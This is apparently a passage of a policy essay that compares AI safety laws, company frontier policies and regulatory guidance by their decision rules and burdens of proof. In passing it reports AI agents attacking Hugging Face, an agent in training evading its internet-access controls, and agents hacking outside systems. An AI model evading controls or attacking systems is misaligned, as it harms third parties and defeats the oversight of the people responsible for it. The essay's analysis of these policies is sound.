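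Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied to the letter with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In ordinary policy language, a "low-regret" measure is one that does little harm if the worry proves mistaken. That limits regret only in Safe, whereas minimax regret also counts regret in Dangerous. Suppose a measure loses 2 points in Safe and does nothing to prevent catastrophe in Dangerous. Its regrets on the running table are 2 and 40, so its largest regret is twice License's. A list of such measures satisfies minimax regret only if some of them also work in Dangerous.

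Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. He gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He hoped this would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

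Martin Wolf, the Financial Times economics commentator, gave a more general justification in a column that The Irish Times published as *'I told you so' will be too late*. He wrote that slowing is rational "when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". This is the plainest statement of catastrophe-triggered precaution among the texts discussed here. Wolf sees three possible futures if governments carry on as they are. The worries may turn out to be exaggerated. A survivable disaster may force governments to regulate, as the thalidomide disaster did for medicines in the 1960s. Or a catastrophe may happen, after which it would be too late to act on the lesson.

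Wolf's rule has no plausibility threshold, and "unknown, perhaps huge" could describe many new technologies, though the requirement that the harm be hard to contain excludes some of them. He also sets the trigger lower than human extinction, since he thinks rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. This makes the rule easier to apply, because the attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence for a larger attack of the same kind than for the end of humanity. But a government that accepted the lower trigger would have to restrict more technologies, and more often.

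Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can change that chance by how they build. For him, an option changes p, whereas the running table holds p fixed and lets an option change only what happens in each state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slower pace lowers the payoff in Safe by 10 points and halves the probability of Dangerous. Its expected value is then 90(1 − p/2), or 90 − 45p. This exceeds Proceed's when p is above about 18 percent, and always exceeds Pause's, since it never falls below 45. If slowing removes only a tenth of the danger, its expected value is 90 − 81p, which exceeds Proceed's only when p is above about 53 percent and falls below Pause's when p is above about 62 percent. Amodei and the people who want a halt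 could therefore agree on p and still disagree, because they have different views of how much a slower pace reduces the danger.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show whether the last two reasons are enough for Amodei to oppose a pause, since a verified treaty would remove only the first.

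Amodei reasons from the worst case about China. The Indian Express quotes his condition that any agreement must have "ironclad verifiability" or else be so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". He wants to be sure that his side could survive Chinese cheating, whatever its probability, which is close to maximin with a floor. He does not ask for the same assurance about AI itself, and accepts that nobody can reduce its risk to precisely zero.

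### What Amodei would put into law

The November essay contains five principles for legislation covering only frontier companies. Developers would assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable. Every company would admit embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. Finally, regulators could stop models that passed a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for them.

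These principles combine a license with a speed limit. The waiting period would hold AI-driven improvement to about four to six generations a year, however fast the models could work, and a qualified agency could extend it. This resembles a simple version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, which also tightens when the regulator learns something worrying. But the agency would need good evidence within two or three months, or the period would expire and development would resume by default.

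Amodei's outline divides the burden of proof between developers, who must submit to assessment, and regulators, who must find an unacceptable risk to block a model. It does not specify whether a developer must pass the tests or merely not fail them, which would decide the outcome when results are inconclusive. In June, Anthropic had proposed a firmer policy framework that would require developers to show how they had reduced a defined list of catastrophic risks and to answer to an agency with power to act (Anthropic, 2026).

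The company has also begun to apply some of the principles to itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027, and will delay it further if its safeguards are not ready. The company is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

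### Company thresholds

Most leading developers have written their own rules. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In its original 2024 survey, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

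OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI applied this threshold in August 2026. According to Reuters, it said that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and as a precaution it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In the same weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused, for two weeks, some of the training meant to prepare models for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it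 to selected customers two days later, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. The threshold therefore worked like a license that the company issued to itself, because it triggered stronger safeguards and OpenAI decided when they were good enough.

A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training evaded the controls on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI stopped most tool use by its most capable models, including in training, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI was now responding to observed behavior rather than a capability level, but the condition for resuming was again its own confidence.

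Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy also included a pledge to pause if the company could not provide adequate safeguards, but a February 2026 revision dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

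Yet Anthropic did pause some of its training at the end of that summer, after its agents hacked outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei says the delay to its next model was not a response to any incident. As far as outsiders can tell, the company was more cautious in both cases than its written policy required.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the companies. He grants that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic's restraint may be sincere, but it depends on people who lose a great deal by continuing it.

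### Does a trigger that yields to rivals still count as precaution?

Companies defend an exception for competition by saying that stopping alone would not remove the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The table with a rival gives the argument some support. If the rival proceeds whatever happens, a pause has the same worst case as proceeding, so it is hard to defend as a precaution.

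That table assumes that either every company's AI is dangerous or none is. If the risks are instead independent, a company does reduce the total risk by stopping. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of their systems. If both continue, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent. If one stops, the chance falls to 10 percent. The worst case is the same, but its probability is nearly halved.

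The exception also undermines the commitment when competition is close, when a pause matters most. Suppose two companies have each promised to stop at a dangerous capability only if they have a significant lead. If they are level, neither has a lead, so both continue, although each would have stopped if the other had been far behind. Each additional strong competitor makes a pause less likely, even though the systems are no less dangerous.

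If two companies each promised to stop if the other did, and could check on each other, both would stop. In the stag hunts that Carlsmith describes, this kind of commitment moves the players from racing to restraint. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. By contrast, rivals learn from Anthropic's exception for a company without a clear lead only that Anthropic will keep going if they do.

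OpenAI's 2025 framework also had an exception. The company could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change, and that it remained more protective than the competitor. This keeps the main feature of precaution, because the company has to show that relaxing its safeguards is harmless before it does so. Anthropic's exception, as reported, depends on its position in the race, regardless of how dangerous its model is. A company that follows it weighs danger against competitive position, as someone maximizing expected value would, which may be reasonable but is not precautionary.

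### State and European law

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training a very large model. It would also have barred them from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. "Unreasonable" is a term from accident law, where courts commonly weigh the cost of a safeguard against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. This is a rough form of expected-value reasoning, though opponents attacked the bill as precautionary.

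When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he asked for rules informed by empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was therefore asking for evidence of danger short of a disaster, but did not say how much. Development continues until someone supplies that evidence, so the burden of proof falls on those who want a restriction.

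A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk far below extinction, at a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

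Under SB 53, California cannot order a halt, but it can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. In effect, the state enforces whatever decision rule each company has chosen, including any exception for competition. A company can also choose a different rule for legal compliance. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he expects companies to write one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary.

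New York's RAISE Act, like California's legislation, changed from a bar on unreasonably dangerous releases to a publication requirement. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on terms that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law both already require published safety frameworks and accounts of each frontier model's capabilities and risks.

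The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can require mitigation when its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

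Developers therefore have to look for danger at their own expense, but the Commission has to substantiate its concern before it can order them to reduce that danger. This is a proportionate form of precaution, because regulators can impose the duties without a reliable probability of catastrophe but need considerably more than a possibility of one to stop a product. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to define in advance which risks they will accept, so companies set much of the rule here as well.

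### The White House Accord and export controls

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to verify that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord is not a law and sets neither a common auditor nor a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

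The signatories of the White House AI accord did not agree on any level of danger at which a company must stop. Their text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits them to fix the problems they find but gives no instructions for problems they cannot fix. They acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops. For now, the policy is to proceed with internal checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described this approach as "self-policing" and that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

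The same government has imposed much stronger restrictions by other means. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Officials acted as a precaution, based on what the models could do and without estimating how likely anyone was to misuse them, and they restored access within weeks. Nobody had published the threshold, so developers could not have known it in advance.

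### Circular A-4

A federal agency writing binding rules for frontier AI would normally have to justify them under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. The circular calls for comparing a rule's benefits with its costs, so its decision rule is explicitly expected value. It covers official agency rules, not statutes or voluntary agreements.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed changing the circular to deal with catastrophes. He rejected the precautionary principle as theoretically unjustified, indeterminate in practice and politically implausible. Agencies would instead estimate costs and benefits in numbers and add a careful argument in words, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives a result too fragile to rely on alone. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies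 to ignore a danger merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cutoff, and he wanted them to stop doing so. That would rule out a numerical plausibility threshold.

Part of his case against precaution is that officials always have probabilities, whether they admit it or not. He cites the "Dutch book" argument, which says that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept bets that together lose money for certain. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if catastrophe happens, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to receive $1. This shows that her odds should be consistent, but not that she needs a single set of them. Someone who will pay only 30 cents for either ticket, because she thinks the probability lies between 30 and 70 percent, never faces a sure loss. Phillips-Robins replies to such objections that people can refuse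 a bet but policymakers cannot refuse to decide. That is true, but an official who judges policies by their worst expected value across a range of probabilities is still deciding.

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The revision kept cost-benefit analysis but let agencies account for risk aversion, so they could value preventing a rare, enormous loss at more than the expected loss. It also replaced the standard annual discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a rate of 2 percent. A loss of $1 billion in 50 years counts as about $370 million today at 2 percent, $230 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent.

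In January 2025, little more than a year after the revision, Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. That version suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, a suggestion Sunstein criticized. For a danger that may arrive before the data do, this is close to the opposite of what Wolf recommends.

### The documents compared

In the table, "stated" means that the drafters described the rule, whether or not they named it. "Inferred" means that the rule follows from the trigger, the burden of proof and the conditions for ending the restriction.

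| Document | What triggers restriction | Who carries the burden of proof | When restriction ends | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Developers | After at least six months, with protocols in place | Catastrophe-triggered precaution (stated) |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Developers | With scientific consensus and public support | Precaution plus consent (inferred) |
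| MIRI's proposed agreement | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Developers | When development no longer carries the danger | Precaution, or expected value at high odds (inferred) |
| Miotti in TIME, 2026 | Developing superintelligence | Developers | No end given | Maximin for one technology (inferred) |
| AI 2040: Plan A | The approach of superintelligence | Companies, through openness | Around 2040 | Expected value with rough odds (inferred) |
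| Pacing the Frontier letter | None yet | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Option value (stated) |
| Wolf's column | Unknown, perhaps huge risks that are hard to contain | Those who would go ahead | Not given | Catastrophe-triggered precaution (stated) |
| Amodei's two essays | Large capability gains without matching safety | Divided between developers and regulators | After 60 to 90 days, or when safety catches up | Expected value (inferred) |
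| OpenAI's Critical level | A dangerous capability the company can't rule out | The company, judging itself | When the company trusts its safeguards | Precaution with a conditional exception for rivals (inferred) |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, if the company has a clear lead | The company, judging itself | When the company trusts its safeguards | Expected value, allowing for rivals (inferred) |
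| SB 1047 veto | Empirical evidence of danger | Those who want restriction | Not applicable | Proceed until there is evidence (stated) |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Each company's own thresholds | Developers disclose, the state proves violations | As each company's framework provides | Whatever the company has chosen (inferred) |
| EU AI Act | A serious and substantiated concern | Developers assess, the Commission justifies orders | When the concern is resolved | Proportionate precaution (inferred) |
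| White House Accord | None | Companies, with outside auditors | Not applicable | Proceed with internal checks (inferred) |
| Circular A-4 | Benefits of a rule exceed its costs | The agency | When the agency changes the rule | Expected value (stated) |

Minimax regret is missing from the last column, even though it picks License on the running table and most of the legislative proposals resemble License. Their drafters seem to have reached the middle option by compromise. None of the triggers names a probability of catastrophe. Drafters use capabilities, computing power or the word "unreasonable" instead, because an auditor can count computing operations and test what a model can do but can't audit a probability. But anyone who sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, or at Critical instead of High, has decided how much danger to accept below it. The dispute over the odds becomes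 a dispute over where to set the threshold, and the assumptions about danger are harder to see.
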